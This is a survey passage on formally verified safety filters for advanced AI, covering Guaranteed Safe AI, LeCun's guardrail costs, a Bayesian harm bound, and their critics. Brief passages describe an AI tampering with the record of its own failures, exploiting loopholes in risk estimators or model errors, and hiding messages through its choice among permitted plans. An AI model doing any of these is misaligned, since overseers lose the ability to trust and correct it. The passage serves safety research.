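Passing the test supports the rule only for scenes like those tested and for predictions that remain accurate. A filter may separate every pair with a person in the corridor and still let the robot drive over a power cable if nobody labelled images with cables.

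## Proposals to constrain advanced AI systems in this way

Some researchers want to constrain AI systems that manage electricity grids or design DNA sequences much as engineers constrain a robot. A robot's designer can take test pictures of a corridor with and without a person in it, but nobody can collect a comparable set for these systems.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The broadest proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It describes a family of designs with three components.

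- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is a program that uses the world model to check the system against the specification. It returns a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them. The design is therefore a safety filter, but it is far more ambitious than the filters on robots because the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. In one example, an AI system designs biological sequences, the specification forbids sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease.

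Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
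|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

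On the scales used by Dalrymple and colleagues, a robot planner with a neural-network model and a hand-written list of forbidden regions has a level 1 world model and a level 3 specification. They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

Below level 5 of the world model, a guarantee is relative to the model. It states that an action is safe if the world behaves as the model predicts. A flawless proof that the car stops within 8.33 metres is no help if the real car needs 10. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for allowing for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, that is 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and 99.9% if it is one in a million. (Strictly, $\epsilon$ has to limit the chance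 of an error at each step given that none has happened yet.)

The design includes precautions in case its model is wrong. A monitor compares observations with predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because switching off a car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. Operators can also let the verifier's approval expire after a fixed time, which shortens the period each proof has to cover.

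### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company AMI Labs, proposes building safety rules into the planner instead of checking its outputs afterwards. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an architecture of six modules, including a world model and a module that calculates costs. In his April 2026 lecture *World Models* (not the survey of the same name), LeCun describes model predictive control in a latent space, where a task objective scores the predicted final state and *guardrail objectives* score the predicted states along the way.

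The architecture also plans at several levels. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the upper level might plan to reach the airport and take a flight. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails, so a designer could restrict both which journeys the system plans and how it carries them out.

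If the planner is the only component that can act, no action bypasses the guardrails. It is less clear how strictly they would constrain the planner. LeCun's slides describe a search "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests hard constraints, but the diagrams label the guardrails as costs. If the planner simply adds these to the task cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a violation, as it could in System III. Meta AI's description also assumes that every module is differentiable, and a yes-or-no rule provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based search. A graded penalty would fit the architecture better, but it would have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from a violation.

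LeCun also wants world models to ignore irrelevant detail, so the latent states could again lack facts that a guardrail depends on. In his lecture, he presents robots that plan with learned models but no results with guardrails, and he calls the complete architecture a "long-term vision".

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses many world models because any single one may be wrong. Each model, or *theory* $i$, predicts what the system will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability $P(i)$ times the probability it assigned to the observed data. The filter then evaluates each action using the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible.

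To decide which theories are plausible, the filter ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $I_t$ be the set of theories it keeps at time $t$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds at every time and for every action that

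$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\ \le\ \max_{i\in I_t}P(\text{harm}\mid i).$$

The proof is short. Unlucky data can make the true theory look less probable, but the chance that its probability *ever* falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, its probability stays above $\alpha$. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the filter keeps the true theory, and the maximum can't be lower than the harm the true theory predicts.

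Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid proposes to switch off a line for repairs. Three theories differ on how much the remaining lines would heat up. Engineers first run a trial at low load, and the lines stay cool. They repeat the trial and get the same result.

| Heating of the other lines | Prior | Chance of a cool trial | Probability after one cool trial | Probability after two | Chance of a blackout |
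|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 50% | 90% | 86.5% | 97.0% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 30% | 20% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 2% |
| Severe | 20% | 5% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 40% |

The engineers accept a blackout risk of 5% and choose $\delta=5\%$. Any of the three theories may be true, and the smallest prior is 20%, so $\alpha$ must be below $0.05\cdot0.2=0.01$. They choose 0.009. After one trial, the filter keeps the third theory because 1.9% is above the 0.9% threshold, so the bound is 40% and the filter blocks the action. A filter that averaged over the theories would have estimated a risk of 1.1% and allowed it. After the second trial, the filter drops the third theory, the bound falls to 2%, and the engineers can switch off the line. If the third theory is true, the chance that the filter ever drops it is at most 5%.

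The theorem allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, but it makes other strong assumptions. The list of theories must be finite or countable, and it must include the true theory with a positive prior probability. If the real danger is a fault that none of the three theories covers, the bound guarantees nothing. The designer needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior to choose $\alpha$, and the program must calculate the probabilities exactly. The bound applies to each action separately, so the risk still adds up over a run.

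A longer list of theories is more likely to contain the truth, but it makes the filter more cautious. With a million equally probable theories and $\delta=5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005, so the filter keeps theories that the data have almost refuted. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with 1,024 theories. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, and an "explosion" ended the run if the reward exceeded a threshold. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the filter rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as simple averaging, but the theorem gives no guarantee in this experiment for any $\alpha$ above 0.001.

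A designer can give this method a hand-written definition of harm or have it treat the meaning of harm as uncertain. The second option could help against a system that tampers with the record of its own failures. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm happens, and another predicts only whether the record will show harm. While the record is accurate, both fit the data equally well, so with a small enough $\alpha$ the filter probably keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the filter can then block the first attempt. Someone still has to ensure that the list of candidate theories includes such a theory.

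### Specifying harm

A robot's designers can use forbidden regions and speed limits, but there is no such formula for "do no harm", and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a planner optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may therefore have to be very accurate when the planner is strong. The online post *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* raises the same objection to guardrail costs, warning that simple choices, such as making human pain a cost, could lead a sufficiently advanced system to catastrophe. For example, a system that minimised pain might decide to keep everyone sedated.

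Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives an example that even people find hard to judge. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so it is unclear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid it.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a specification only has to define which states are off limits in one setting, such as an electricity grid, and doesn't have to contain everything people value. In some designs, the verifier need only check that a simple backup controller could still take over, as in SOOPER and RECREG. This simplifies verification, but the designer still has to specify what the backup controller must prevent.

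Proponents also point out that other approaches to AI safety have to state what a system should do, and that the public can at least inspect a written specification. Both points are fair, but neither makes harm easier to define. Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open a domain for a formal safety rule.

### Modelling bodies, people and institutions

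Much of the dispute about world models concerns viruses. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such a model would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

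Ammann replies that a model can be *sound* without being precise. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be true and may be all that a safety proof needs. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein can help the virus enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells.

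This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes an easier task in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the DNA synthesis machine would make only those. The machine would need no model of the body, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

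Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and requiring the verifier to check them all. Suppose a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Within one second, the pedestrian can be anywhere in a circle of radius 2 metres, and a robot can easily stay outside it. Within a minute, the radius is 120 metres, and the robot could hardly drive anywhere in a town. Short plans that end in a safe stop avoid this problem.

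Institutions are harder because their reactions may take months and may have no safe stopping point. If an AI system proposes a new electricity tariff, customers might use less power, buy batteries or elect a government that abolishes the tariff. A model that allows every reaction would probably make it impossible to prove any tariff safe. If the designer leaves some reactions out, the guarantee depends on leaving out the right ones. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Ammann largely concedes the point, writing that the approach suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, and is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

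Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because the AI system needs to predict the effects of only the plan it has chosen, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The system's own model might also be impossible to inspect.

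### Strong optimisers and small errors

A more capable system can search more plans, including more that the model misjudges. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan per million plans searched. A search of 500 plans has a 0.05% chance of including such a plan, while a search of 10 million will almost certainly include one and will choose it if it scores highest. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor estimate of the $\epsilon$ in $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

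Wang and colleagues note that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risks.

Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it then gains nothing by optimizing further for safety. But the system still earns reward by finding better plans for its task, and some of those plans may exploit an error in the model.

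Ammann proposes removing the AI system's choice among plans that meet the specification. If eight plans qualify, the system can convey three bits by picking one, and over many tasks it could pass a hidden message to another system. If the verifier also proves that the solution is unique, the system can only give it or decline to answer, which conveys one bit at most. Few practical tasks have a single correct solution, so she suggests limiting the choice in other cases. This would restrict hidden messages, but a unique solution can still be harmful if the world model is wrong.

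### Whether verification can scale

Dickson's example of successful verification is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the software's own code would not make it fail, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson adds that no one has proved that self-driving cars won't crash, although such a proof would be very valuable.

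The proponents expect AI systems to do much of the proof writing. Finding a proof is hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. Ammann reports that success rates on miniF2F, a theorem-proving benchmark, rose from 26% to 63% in the year before her post. Such progress makes the verifier more feasible but helps less with the other components, because a proof assistant can't check whether a model of a power grid matches the real grid.

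*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a more fundamental limit. It encodes an AI system's input, its output and the rule as one string $x$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. The theorem states that for any fixed, sound proof system and any sufficiently large $n$, the proof system can't prove any statement of the form "$x$ obeys the rule *and* $K(x)>n$". If it could, a program shorter than $n$ could search through all proofs until it found such a statement and then print $x$, which contradicts $K(x)>n$.

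Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all rule-abiding cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the obstacle is proving that a case is complex, and a safety verifier doesn't have to prove that. Suppose the rule limits a robot's speed to 1 m/s, the input is a huge image of random noise, and the output is 0.5 m/s. The case is extremely complex, but the verifier only has to compare two numbers.

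### Demonstrations and plans

In the comments on Ammann's post, a blunter critic who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper called the approach "vaporware" (a product that is announced but never delivered) and asked for a demonstration project. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old, and that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, and others were funding many projects that should serve as tests.

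The working demonstrations cover parts of the design.

| Work | What people have shown | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a small operating-system core | Engineers have formally verified the whole program | The physical world; the work took a great deal of skilled labour |
| Extracting an algorithm from a neural network | A program turned a network's method for adding numbers into Python code, and a proof showed that the code adds all numbers correctly | Anything beyond a toy task |
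| Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot | A simplified model of the bat's rubber was good enough to beat most people | A certified limit on the model's error |
| The filter by Bengio and colleagues | It ran on a simulated ten-action task | Realistic theories and a realistic definition of harm |

Ammann mentions the operating system and the table-tennis robot. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author of the original paper, gave the second example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. None of the four combines a learned world model of an open environment, a broad definition of harm and a verifier.

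*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), published in a conference track for visionary ideas, proposes a design, not yet implemented, for an agent that keeps verifying its world model as it learns. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a small program describing how the environment seems to work. A verifier would check this program against the specification and return counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The agent would then act, collect more data and repeat the process.

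Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mainly in one corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but its data contain nothing about the forklifts that drive through it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data, which requires an estimate of how wrong the model may be there. Delgrange says current estimates are conservative and often assume either that the data distribution never changes or that the agent has already explored every state.
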